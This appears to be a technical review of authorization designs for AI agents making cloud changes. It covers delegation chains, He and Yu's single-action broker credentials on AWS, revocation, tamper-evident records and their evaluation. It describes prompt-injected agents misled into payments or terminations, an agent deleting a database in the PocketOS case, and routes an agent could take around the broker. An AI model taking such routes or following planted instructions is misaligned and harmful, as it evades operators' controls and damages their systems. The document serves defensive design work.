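*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes an authorization system in which agents may exchange messages, but a message doesn't let its recipient use the sender's tokens. This restricts permission but not authority, since the sender could persuade the recipient to use the recipient's own tokens. As a partial remedy, AgentCap tracks where sensitive details came from. It refuses a payment if the payee appears only in a document the agent read and not in a trusted source, such as the user's instructions. An attacker could still prompt a payment whose details are all legitimate, for instance by persuading the agent to pay a real bill early.

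Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, proposes a more general rule, that permission should depend on the chain of events that led to a request. If an agent presents the same key and token for two writes, the system should allow the one that continues a task with write access and refuse the one that continues a task without it. Gallo proves that authority can't grow along a valid chain, but blocking requests from outside the chain also requires a system that monitors every action and correctly identifies its cause. The cause is hard to identify when the agent is a language model, which may have read a dozen documents before it acts.

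### How much a proxy can do with one action

If an attacker gains influence over the agent while it has permission to terminate batch-07, the most the attacker can obtain is that termination, which the evaluators have already approved. The attacker may be able to choose when it happens within the five minutes, or to prevent it. Limiting the credential to one action therefore removes most of the harm that a standing role would allow, even if no one detects the proxy.

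Non-transferability works much less well for access to information than for changes. An agent with permission to read a customer table once can send its contents to any number of people long after the credential expires. Miller and Shapiro's example is of this kind. The prototype by He and Yu covers only changes, so its results don't apply to this problem.

The attacker can also have the agent propose terminating a different server. The evaluators may reject the proposal on the facts, but the agent's good record is weaker evidence if somebody else may be directing it.

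### The argument for allowing delegation

If nobody can prevent proxies, a ban on delegation may only push people towards worse methods. Karp's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* describes someone who may query and update a database and wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. The system won't let them issue a credential for queries alone, so they are tempted to give the program their own. If they do, the program can change the database in their name, and the records won't show which of them did what. Karp would rather ask holders not to delegate, require a justification when they do, and log it.

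This objection is strong against a ban on delegating broad permissions, but weaker against He and Yu's ban. A credential for terminating one server can't be narrowed into something safer to delegate, and an agent can't share a credential that stays with the broker. Karp's milder rule also relies on most people wanting to comply, so it offers little protection when an agent is following a planted instruction.

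Delegation is more useful when one agent divides a large job among others. AgentCap permits this under a narrowing rule. If an agent's token has action $a$, resource $r$, a budget of $b$ uses, expiry time $e$ and remaining depth $d$, the token it passes on must satisfy

$$a' = a, \qquad r' = r, \qquad b' \le b, \qquad e' \le e, \qquad d' < d$$

The depth is the number of further handoffs allowed. It falls with each handoff, so every chain of handoffs must end. Suppose a supervising agent may restart a company's test servers, and the company's policy lets it pass some of this work to a worker, which may in turn use a helper.

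| | Supervisor | Worker | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action** | Restart | Restart | Restart |
| **Resource** | Test servers | Test servers | Test servers |
| **Uses** | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **Expires** | 14:30 | 14:10 | 14:05 |
| **Remaining depth** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the helper asks to restart a server, AgentCap's gateway confirms that the helper is the agent named in the token and belongs to the same session. It then checks that the worker signed the helper's token, the supervisor signed the worker's, and the policy engine signed the supervisor's. The limits must not loosen from one token to the next, and nobody may have revoked any of the three. If someone revokes the worker's token at 14:03, the helper's stops working too. A helper token set to expire at 14:20 would be invalid from the start, because the worker's token expires at 14:10.

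The rule compares each token only with its parent, so the supervisor could give three uses to each of four workers and every comparison would succeed, even though the total is 12. The gateway therefore also has to count all uses against the original five. A depth limit restricts the length of a chain but not its breadth. If each agent delegates to ten others, a depth of three allows 1,110 recipients. Karp objects to depth limits because a limit of three may suit a business partner today and fail when the partner adds a security step.

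### A signed chain that records the purpose

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) keeps the whole history of a delegation in one token. The person or system that starts the job signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum delegation depth. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the recipient, the narrower permission and the purpose. The agent that does the work may add a last block with a digest of the result and the cost.

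In the restart example, the supervisor could limit the worker to two named servers, and the worker could limit the helper to one of them, "to finish an update". Under AgentCap's narrowing rule, the resource stays the same at each step, so the helper's token still covers every test server. AIP is closer to what Karp's database user needs. Its public-key signatures also let a service verify the chain without being able to forge one, which macaroons don't offer.

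The purpose is useful to an investigator, but it is only what the delegating agent wrote. Suresh and Gao likewise don't treat the intent that AgentCap requires an agent to declare as evidence that the request is benign. An agent with something to hide can also leave out AIP's last block, which is optional.

Long chains have little overhead. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. Prakash also tried 600 attacks of six kinds, and the system rejected them all. Suresh and Gao ran two public benchmarks once each and report that none of the 2,003 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 with AgentCap in place. Those benchmarks test whether planted text can mislead a single agent, so they are poor evidence about delegation. Suresh and Gao tested delegation in scenarios they built themselves, and AgentCap blocked every unauthorized action.

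### Choosing between a ban and a chain

With He and Yu's credential, a worker that wants to terminate a server has to submit its own proposal, and the evaluators look at that server. In AgentCap and AIP, later agents act within limits that someone set earlier, so a chain has the same weakness as approving a whole class of actions.

Chains therefore suit much the same work, such as restarting test servers, especially when the details become clear only during the work. They also suit document searches split among several agents, if every agent is allowed to see the documents. For terminations, payments and changes to administrators' rights, the ban on transfer is better, because handing over the credential would save only a new vote, which takes a fraction of a second if programs do the voting, and would add another agent that somebody could mislead.

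A company can still divide dangerous work among agents by delegating the right to propose actions. The supervisor could use a signed chain like AIP's to let a worker propose terminating up to three test servers before 18:00, while the broker kept every credential. The ban in He and Yu allows this because it applies only to the credential. The evaluators would judge each proposed termination separately, and the record would show which agent made the proposal and which agent had asked for it.

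## Issuing and enforcing the credential on a cloud platform

The cloud provider has to accept each credential, even if the broker keeps them all. AWS doesn't issue credentials for a single action, so He and Yu build theirs from the temporary keys it does issue. Those keys can enforce some of the limits on terminating batch-07, but the broker has to enforce the rest.

### The server's path through the prototype

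The prototype is about 4,500 lines of Go, split into separate services. A request to terminate batch-07 would pass through them as follows.

1. **Gateway.** The intent gateway receives the agent's proposal, checks its form, and replaces the name batch-07 with the identifier AWS uses for that server, such as i-1234567890abcdef0.
2. **Justification engine.** This service gathers the facts about the server and writes the Justification Proof.
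3. **Evaluators.** Each evaluator runs as a separate AWS Lambda function, a small program that AWS starts on demand. The coordinator then applies the approval rule.
4. **Broker.** After an approval, the broker translates the boundary into a session policy, which lists what one temporary session may do.
5. **Security Token Service (STS).** The broker sends the policy to STS, the part of AWS that issues temporary keys. STS returns a key identifier, a secret key and a session token, which work only together.
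6. **Final check.** The broker confirms that the credential fits the boundary, compares the command with it, and checks the traffic again.
7. **Call.** The command goes to AWS, signed with the temporary keys. AWS checks the session's permissions and begins to shut the server down.

If the gateway's records link the name batch-07 to the wrong server, every later check will compare the command with the wrong identifier and find a match. The evaluators should therefore see both the name and the identifier.

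OpenKedge also used STS to enforce its execution contracts, but STS issued the temporary keys to the agent itself. AWS can enforce a contract's limits on action, resource and time no matter who holds the keys, but it can't enforce the traffic condition. An agent with its own keys could skip that check by sending the command straight to AWS, so the later design needs the command to go through the broker.

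### A session policy for batch-07

He and Yu don't publish any of their session policies. A minimal one for this termination could look like this, with an invented account number and times in UTC:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:TerminateInstances",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:us-east-1:111122223333:instance/i-1234567890abcdef0",
    "Condition": {
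      "DateGreaterThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-05T14:00:00Z"},
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2026-10-05T14:05:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

- **Version** identifies the edition of AWS's policy language. The date has nothing to do with this particular policy.
- **Statement** contains the permissions, of which there is only one here.
- **Effect** makes the statement a permission instead of a denial.
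- **Action** is the termination of servers. EC2 is the AWS service that rents them out.
- **Resource** is the server's full name in AWS, which includes its region and the customer's account.
- **Condition** adds two tests, and the permission applies only while both are true. AWS compares the time of each request with 14:00 and 14:05.

The policy doesn't have to forbid anything, because AWS denies any action that no policy allows. It covers a single named server, whereas an example from AWS covers every server tagged "purpose=test" in a region, which is too open-ended for a boundary.

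A session policy grants nothing by itself. The broker requests the keys with an operation called AssumeRole, in which it has to name an existing role. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the session gets only the permissions that appear in both the role and the session policy:

$$P_{\text{session}} = P_{\text{role}} \cap P_{\text{policy}}$$

If the role can terminate any server, this session can terminate only batch-07. If the role can terminate only test servers and batch-07 is a production server, the session can't terminate anything.

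The one exception to the rule involves resources, such as storage buckets, that have their own policies. Such a policy can grant permissions to a particular session by name. AWS adds those permissions after it creates the session, so the session policy doesn't limit them. A company that uses this design for storage has to check the buckets' policies too.

AWS limits session policies to 2,048 characters. The policy above has about 300 without spaces and line breaks, and each additional server would add 66, so about 27 servers would fit. The actual maximum number of servers may be lower because AWS also compresses the policy and applies a second limit to the result. He and Yu's longest policy was at most 1.8 kilobytes, which is within the character limit. However, their typical policy had three permission statements, and terminating batch-07 takes only one. The other two may cover harmless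 lookups, but readers can't check this without an example.

The broker can test a policy before relying on it. AWS's *terminate-instances* describes a "dry run", which checks whether the caller has permission to terminate a server but does not terminate it. At 14:00 the broker could use the new keys for two dry runs, one for batch-07 and one for another server. If AWS would permit the second termination, the policy is too broad and the broker should discard the keys.

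### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The shortest session that AWS's AssumeRole allows is 900 seconds (15 minutes), so the broker can't use it to issue keys that last only 300 or 120 seconds, the typical lifetimes in He and Yu's prototype. If the broker doesn't request a duration, the session lasts an hour.

The reported lifetimes must therefore not be those of the keys. He and Yu write that they enforce the time limit through short sessions and "broker-side expiry checks", but only the broker's checks could stop a command after five minutes. Those checks are enough as long as every command goes through the broker. But if somebody copies keys that STS issued at 14:00, the copy works until 14:15, three times as long as the evaluators approved. In an emergency with a 120-second limit, the copy works for seven and a half times the limit.

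The date condition in the policy above solves this. After 14:05 the keys are still genuine, but AWS refuses every command signed with them because the only permission they carry no longer applies. AWS's published example uses the condition to limit access to a three-month period, but the times are exact to the second, so it works equally well for five minutes. He and Yu don't mention using a date condition. The condition adds only about 120 characters to the policy and enforces the five-minute limit even on a stolen copy of the keys.

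### Copied keys and withdrawn approvals

AWS's temporary keys are bearer credentials, so an outsider who obtains them can use them until the session ends, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. The token used in the PocketOS deletion was sent in the request. AWS's keys are slightly safer because a request carries a signature made with the secret key, not the key itself, so someone who sees one request can't compose a different one.

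A company can make copied keys less useful by restricting where they work. The example policy in AWS's *Amazon EC2* denies termination requests from outside a chosen range of network addresses. If the range contains only the broker's addresses, a thief would have to send the request from one of the broker's machines.

Withdrawing a credential is harder. Suppose an engineer realizes at 14:02 that batch-07 is a standby. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that issued keys remain valid until they expire and "cannot be revoked". But AWS checks the keys' permissions at every request, so an administrator can make the keys useless by removing those permissions.

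AWS's console has a button for revoking sessions, but it acts on the whole role, denying access to every session created before the click or within roughly 30 seconds after it. If the broker uses one role for all its work, pressing the button stops every approved change in progress. The administrator can write a denial for a single session if the broker gave that session a distinct name. But AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that policy changes may take a few minutes to take effect, so a five-minute credential may expire first.

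The engineer should therefore tell the broker to refuse the command, which works immediately if the broker hasn't sent the command yet. If somebody else may have the keys, the engineer can also turn on termination protection, a server setting that makes AWS reject requests to terminate the server. Permission to turn that setting off must then be granted as carefully as permission to terminate.

### What AWS leaves to the broker

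| Limit on terminating batch-07 | What AWS can enforce | What the broker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Only termination** | The action | Nothing more |
| **Only this server** | The server's identifier | Make sure the identifier is the right one |
| **14:00 to 14:05** | The exact times, with a date condition | Enforce the limit alone if it leaves out the condition |
| **No traffic** | Nothing | Check just before the call |
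| **Only once** | Nothing, though repeating a termination is harmless | Keep a record of uses |
| **Only the approved options** | Nothing under this policy | Compare the whole command |
| **Only the right holder** | A range of network addresses | Keep the keys to itself |

AWS normally lets a server's operating system shut down in an orderly way before terminating the server. The caller can set an option to skip this step, but doing so may damage data. The policy above permits termination either way, so if the evaluators approved only termination with an orderly shutdown, the broker has to reject any command that skips it.

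### Google Cloud, Kubernetes and Vault

Google Cloud lets an administrator attach a condition to a grant of permissions. The condition can set a time limit and, for many kinds of resource, name the resource. For example, the broker could grant the right to terminate one server until 14:05. This changes an account's permissions instead of creating a narrow session, so the broker should also remove the grant afterwards to prevent old grants from accumulating.

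Kubernetes, which runs programs across a group of machines, can permit one operation on one named object, such as deleting a particular program. The rule that grants this permission doesn't expire, so the broker has to delete it, and the tokens Kubernetes issues on request last at least ten minutes. Kubernetes has the advantage that it can call a program of the company's choice before it accepts a change. That program could check the traffic before every deletion, including those that don't come through the broker.

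HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, can issue tokens that work only a set number of times, unlike AWS's temporary keys. The limit covers only requests to Vault, so an agent that uses a one-use Vault token to obtain AWS keys can then use those keys repeatedly until they expire.

### The broker's standing power

STS can issue keys that terminate batch-07 only if the role behind them already permits that termination. Nobody knows in advance which servers an agent will propose terminating, so the role has to cover all of them, and the broker has to be able to use it at any hour. The company has moved the standing role from the agent to the broker.

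The session policy doesn't restrain the broker, because the broker can leave it out. If it does, whether through a bug or because an attacker controls it, STS issues keys with everything the role permits. The keys last as long as the broker requests, up to a maximum that an administrator sets between one and 12 hours (or one hour, if the broker itself runs under a temporary role). A single termination command can list up to 1,000 servers, so it could delete every server the role covers.

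He and Yu assume that nobody compromises the broker, and they don't claim that their design would survive a compromise of the broker, the evaluators and the evidence store together. The design can still be an improvement if the broker is more trustworthy than the agent, and there are good reasons to think it is. The broker is about 900 lines of code that people can read and test. A company can run it in isolation, on machines that few people can access. It compares commands in a fixed format with a boundary, so a sentence planted in a web page can't manipulate it the way it could manipulate an agent, which has to read unpredictable text to do its job.

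But more than 900 lines of code have to be correct. The broker accepts the other services' output, so a fault in the gateway, the justification engine or the coordinator can also cause it to issue a valid credential for the wrong server. These three services and the broker total 3,450 lines. He and Yu's breakdown of the code doesn't list the seven evaluators, and the company's policies and databases also have to be correct. This is still a manageable amount to review, but He and Yu don't report that anyone outside the project has reviewed it.

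A company can make some of the broker's mistakes harmless. AWS lets the broker attach labels, called session tags, to a session. If the role permits termination only when a label on the session matches one on the server, a session without a label can't terminate anything, even if the broker omits the session policy. This doesn't help against an attacker who controls the broker and can supply any label. Using separate brokers for test and production servers, each with its own role, would limit an attacker who controls one broker to that broker's servers.

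### Other routes to the server

Moving the power to the broker achieves nothing if the agent has another way to terminate the server. The simplest way is to use its old role, if nobody removed that role when the company installed the broker. The agent might also be able to use the broker's role directly, if it is on the list that an administrator maintains and AWS checks to decide who may use that role.

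An agent can also get a server deleted through another program. AWS says that CloudFormation, its service for creating and deleting servers according to a template, makes calls on a user's behalf. An agent that can edit the template could remove batch-07 from it, and CloudFormation would then delete the server. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, with the template in the same role as the file name given to Tymshare's compiler.

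The agent may also be able to cause the same outage without terminating batch-07, by stopping it or blocking its network connections, although someone could reverse either action. A company therefore has to find every action that can cause the effects it wants to prevent. He and Yu's prototype probably covers most of these actions, but they assume that "the governed path is actually interposed" and don't test for ways around it.

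An AWS service control policy is a fairly strong way to close direct routes around the broker. It sets the maximum permissions for the member accounts in a company's AWS organization, and a denial in it overrides any permission granted elsewhere, even for those accounts' root users. The company could use one to deny termination to every role except the broker's. This would also block the sealed administrator account kept for emergencies, unless the company made an exception. The company would then have to monitor any exceptions and anyone who can edit the policy, since both could allow termination without the broker.

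The platform must also be able to enforce narrow limits. In the PocketOS case, the token gave access to Railway's whole interface. A broker in front of Railway would have had to hold that token and check every command itself. That would still have stopped the agent from deleting the database, provided the agent couldn't find a copy of the token elsewhere. But if the broker had approved the deletion by mistake, Railway would have carried it out.

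### What the credential adds to the broker's checks

A temporary credential is useful when something goes wrong after the broker has issued it. As long as the broker works correctly, it could get the same result without one by holding permanent keys for the role, refusing every command that doesn't match an approval, and sending the others.

Suppose the broker is handling batch-07 and batch-08 at the same time, and a bug attaches the command for batch-08 to the session for batch-07. AWS rejects the command because the session policy permits only the termination of batch-07, whereas permanent keys would have allowed it. The policy also limits the damage if the keys end up in a log file. Whoever finds them can terminate at most one server, rather than every server as with permanent keys. That server was going to be terminated anyway, although the finder could skip the traffic check.

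The credential also lets the company split the broker into two programs. One could issue the keys, and the other could check the traffic and send the commands. He and Yu's broker does both jobs, but separating them would make better use of the credential. The second program, which communicates with the outside world, would no longer need access to the standing role. It would never hold more access than the current approvals allow, so a fault in it would do much less damage.

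A smaller benefit is that investigators could trace the termination to the approval behind it. AWS logs each session's name, which the broker chooses. The name can have up to 64 characters, enough for a SHA-256 digest of the Justification Proof. With permanent keys, the log would show the same account for every command.

AWS's check doesn't protect against mistakes in the session policy. If the broker misreads the boundary and writes a policy for batch-08, its own check may repeat the error, and AWS will enforce the wrong policy. The dry runs described earlier wouldn't catch the error unless a separate program chose the servers to test.

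He and Yu's tests don't measure how much AWS's check adds. When they removed the Execution Identity, all of the agent's attempts to exceed its approval could go ahead, but this removed both the broker's comparison and the temporary keys. A fairer test would keep the comparison, give the broker permanent keys, and introduce faults into the broker. The temporary keys still seem worth having, because the broker took only about a hundredth of a second to issue them.

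## The evidence record and tests of the whole design

AWS's log can show that a session terminated the server batch-07 at 14:02, but not what the evaluators knew about the server, which of them objected, or how much the credential permitted. In He and Yu's design, an append-only record called the Evidence Chain holds all of this.

### What the record contains

The prototype writes each proposal's record in about four entries, which might look like this for batch-07.

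| Entry | Time | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| **Justification** | 13:52 | The agent's proposal, a digest of the facts, the policy version and the Justification Proof |
| **Approval** | 13:53 | Every evaluator's signed answer, the approval rule and the decision |
| **Credential** | 14:00 | A reference to the credential, or the refusal to issue one |
| **Outcome** | 14:02 | The command and AWS's response |

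The record refers to the credential rather than including a full copy, which would expose the keys. It also gives the policy's version number instead of its text, so the company has to keep old policies for as long as it keeps the records. A typical record is 11.2 kilobytes, so 200 changes a day produce about 820 megabytes a year, which costs little to store.

### Re-checking a decision

With the record and version 12 of the policy, an auditor's program can repeat much of the process:

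- derive the boundary again and compare it with the recorded one
- check that every answer has a valid signature and refers to the same Justification Proof
- count the votes again under the approval rule
- confirm that the credential fitted the boundary and the command fitted the credential

A mismatch in any of these means the system broke its own rules or somebody changed the record. He and Yu call this re-checking "replay", which is unrelated to semantic replay.

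The evaluators' answers are harder to repeat. A policy program should give the same answer if the auditor runs the same version of it, but a person or a language model may answer differently. An evaluator may also have used a source outside the Justification Proof, in which case the auditor needs to see what that source contained at the time. A company that requires evaluators to use independent sources should therefore store extracts from those sources.

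Even a perfect replay shows only that the decision followed from the recorded facts, so it can't reveal that batch-07 was an unrecorded standby. The outcome entry won't reveal this either, because it contains AWS's 14:02 response reporting a successful termination, and the outage may come three weeks later when the other machine fails. To learn from such a case, somebody has to link the later incident to the old record.

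False evidence causes the same problem. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a paper on the approval stage, describes a service that re-evaluates past decisions from the stored records. The signature on a piece of evidence shows only where it came from, and He and Yu concede that a compromised but authorized source can still sign false evidence.

### Linked hashes

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the record. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu include in each record a digest of the record before it. In simplified form, the digest of record $i$ is

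$$h_i = H(r_i \parallel h_{i-1})$$

where $r_i$ is the content of the record and $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256.

Suppose there are 600 records and someone deletes an evaluator's objection from record 501. The edit changes that record's digest, which then no longer matches the copy in record 502. Correcting the copy changes record 502's digest, and so on, so the forger has to rewrite all 100 records from 501 to 600.

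A program can recompute the linked hashes in well under a second, so they don't stop a forger who controls the whole database. Someone outside the forger's control must keep a copy of the latest digest. If that person receives it every hour, the forger can change or remove only records from the past hour without leaving a mismatch.

Another defence is to check whether the records' contents are consistent with each other. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which a separate program rejected all 44 records that the experimenters had altered and then rehashed. The test did not involve a real cloud provider.

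### A database that no longer exists

He and Yu's prototype stores its records in Amazon QLDB, an AWS database designed to make tampering detectable. AWS ended support for QLDB on 31 July 2025, according to a notice quoted in *Why has aws decided to abandon?*, a question on AWS's support site. *Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) (Retired)*, a Tutorials Dojo study guide updated that December, also lists the service as fully discontinued. He and Yu published their design about nine months after the shutdown, but they don't mention the shutdown or say when they ran their tests.

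Nobody can now rebuild the prototype exactly as described. Only about 500 lines of code connect it to QLDB, so replacing them shouldn't take long, but the replacement for QLDB also has to provide the tamper evidence. *Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (Amazon QLDB)*, AWS's collection of posts on moving away from the service, presents AWS's Aurora PostgreSQL database as a substitute for "some of the unique capabilities" of QLDB. PieterVanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, points out that Aurora doesn't include cryptographic verification. He works for Microsoft and was promoting a competing product, but the missing verification matters for tamper evidence.

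*Sovereign Execution Broker*, by He and Yu, uses PostgreSQL for its broker, which signs every record it writes. However, the published database tables have no field for the previous record's digest. A signature reveals a change to a record, but if an administrator deletes the whole record, the remaining signatures are still valid. Anyone who copies these tables should add a field for the previous record's digest and send the latest digest somewhere outside the database.

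### The evaluation

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic changes in a simulated cloud environment: 3,500 terminations, 4,500 configuration changes during partial failures, and 2,000 emergency requests. They designed five groups of these changes, 2,400 in total, to be unsafe or adversarial.

| Unsafe cases | Number |
|---|---|
| **Missing information about dependencies** | 900 |
| **Out-of-date facts** | 650 |
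| **A protected resource as the target** | 350 |
| **An attempt to go beyond an approval** | 300 |
| **Malformed answers from evaluators** | 200 |

The evaluation ran the same changes through two simpler systems. One used a standing role with ordinary audit logs, and the other checked each change against policy, then executed it under a standing role.

| Measure | Full design | Standing role | Policy check |
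|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe changes blocked or escalated** | 100% | 0% | 86% |
| **Attempts to go beyond an approval refused** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Resources within reach per approval, on average** | 1 | 450 | 450 |
| **Complete Justification Proofs** | 100% | 0% | 72.4% |
| **Complete evidence records** | 100% | 41.8% | 64.6% |
| **Decisions reconstructed** | 99.9% | 23.0% | 58.7% |

An experiment was hardly needed to show the fall from 450 resources to one, because the credential is defined to cover only one server. The comparisons of records also favour the full design, because completeness depends on fields that the design itself introduced and that the simpler systems were not built to produce.

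A reconstruction counted as a success only if it needed no manual matching of logs, although an investigator would normally match logs by hand when working with the simpler systems. The full design failed in nine of 10,000 cases, all because the experimenters had deliberately removed receipts from outside systems. The results show that keeping everything in one record saves an investigator work, but the test didn't measure how many decisions a patient investigator could reconstruct without it.

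### What the policy check missed

The policy check let through 336 of the 2,400 unsafe changes. He and Yu attribute these failures to out-of-date facts and missing dependencies. But the 2,400 include 300 attempts to go beyond an approval, and the policy check refused none of those. If all 300 went through, at most 36 of the 336 failures can have had any other cause.

In 300 cases, the outcome depended on the limits of the credential. The policy check must have stopped at least 2,064 (98.3%) of the other 2,100 unsafe changes. The full design stopped all 2,100, so its Justification Proofs and seven evaluators made a difference in at most 36 cases.

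By the same arithmetic, a policy check followed by a single-action credential, without the vote, would have stopped at least 2,364 of the 2,400 (98.5%). He and Yu didn't test that combination. A company would most want to see that comparison, because the vote is one of the more complicated parts of the design.

Another possible explanation is that He and Yu scored the 300 attempts differently in the two rows, for example by judging only the original proposal when they counted unsafe changes. In that case, all 336 failures could have come from the 1,550 cases with outdated or missing information. The policy check would have missed 22% of those cases, and the rest of the design would deserve much more credit. It is also unclear how they scored the 200 malformed answers for a system that has no evaluators. Readers can't settle either point from the published totals.

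### What the perfect scores leave out

According to He and Yu, a score of 100% means their prototype enforced the designed rule in a controlled test, not that its policies were right. They chose the failures to test and built the system that had to stop them. The perfect scores of CapLease and commit-time authorization have the same weakness.

The choice of failures matters most for the 900 changes with missing dependency information. For the evaluators to stop all of them, something must have indicated that information was missing. An unrecorded standby would give no such indication, because the database would return a wrong answer instead of no answer, which is much harder to deal with.

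A more serious omission is that He and Yu don't report how many of the 7,600 legitimate changes the prototype wrongly blocked or escalated. This matters because a system that refused everything would also stop every unsafe change. The prototype clearly didn't refuse everything, since it processed all 2,000 emergency requests.

They also combine blocked and escalated changes in one figure, although a person may still approve an escalated change. If the prototype had escalated only 5% of the legitimate changes, people would have had 380 to review. At five minutes each, the reviews would have taken almost 32 hours and added to approval fatigue.

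### Removing one part at a time

In three further tests, He and Yu removed a part of the design to see what it contributed. Such tests are called ablations.

| Part removed | Result |
|---|---|
| **The vote, leaving one evaluator** | 61 of the 200 cases with malformed answers would have gone ahead |
| **The Execution Identity** | All 300 attempts to go beyond an approval could go ahead |
| **The evidence record** | Reconstruction succeeded in 52.1% of cases instead of 99.9% |

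He and Yu conclude that the parts complement each other. The tests support this only weakly, because each one removes a part and measures the failure that part is meant to prevent. For instance, the first ablation measures protection against faulty evaluator programs, but not whether seven evaluators judge a server's dependencies better than one.

Oddly, the full design without its evidence record did worse than the simple policy check's 58.7%. This is probably because the design spreads each decision over more services, so an investigator has more logs to put together. A company that adopts the vote and the broker but postpones the record could therefore find its decisions harder to investigate than before.

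### How long a decision takes

The prototype reached a decision and issued a credential in an average of 58.3 milliseconds.

| Stage | Average (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathering facts and writing the Justification Proof** | 18.5 | 48.9 |
| **Evaluators' answers** | 24.3 | 79.4 |
| **Counting the votes** | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| **Issuing the credential** | 12.4 | 41.2 |
| **Whole decision** | 58.3 | 171.3 |

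The four averages add up exactly to the total, which leaves no separate time for writing the evidence record, a step the design requires.

He and Yu left human approval out of the comparison because it takes minutes and would far outweigh the other delays. That is reasonable for comparing programs, but their design sends some proposed changes to people, and they don't report how many. If one change in a hundred waits five minutes for a person, the average delay rises from 58 milliseconds to about three seconds.

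The time for issuing credentials also looks optimistic. *Sovereign Execution Broker*, by He and Yu, reports that a broker using live AWS services added a median of 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change. Checking the firewall's current state took 85.3 milliseconds of that, and obtaining keys from STS took 46.7. (The paper gives 105.2 for STS elsewhere, but only the lower figure fits the total.) AWS began refusing requests for keys once the broker exceeded about 240 changes per second. Neither the delay nor the rate limit would matter for an agent that terminates three servers a month.

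### Later tests and outside evidence

The tests of that broker filled some gaps in the first evaluation. He and Yu tested nine kinds of fault, with 1,000 cases of each, including reused approvals, changed parameters and resources whose state had changed since approval. The broker rejected every case. In 50 simulated crashes, it never made the same change twice.

When the broker tolerated no change in a resource's state, it refused 4.2% of the requests in a simulated workload. This figure hints at how much legitimate work the rule might block. The background changes in that test included edits to descriptions and tags, many of which would be harmless in practice.

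Their newest design adds the use record that the Execution Identity lacked. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) reports 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions, with exactly one success per permission. In another test, He and Yu deliberately wrote an overly permissive policy, and a harmful action went ahead with a valid permission. All the tests ran on one workstation, with a mock service in place of a real cloud provider. He and Yu say they haven't tested crash recovery, real target services or coverage of every route to a resource, among other things.

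All of this evidence comes from the designers. No independent group seems to have replicated their results, and no company has publicly reported using the design in production. The code and logs for *KedgeFlow* are public, so other researchers could at least repeat its tests.

### When the method is worth its cost

In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, He and Yu recommend the method for risky, infrequent changes, such as new firewall rules or database exports. They advise against it for low-risk operations because it adds delay, storage and complexity.

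Delay and storage are minor drawbacks for such changes, and complexity is a larger one. A company has to write policies that a program can apply, keep its records of dependencies accurate, choose evaluators that don't miss the same problems, and close every other route to its servers. It also has to keep the broker running, since an outage stops every change by every agent.

The evaluation gives little reason to build all of this at once. A company could start with a policy check, a credential limited to one change, and a record of each decision. These would probably provide most of the protection that He and Yu measured. The company could then add the vote for terminations and other irreversible changes, where even a few more catches may be worth the work.
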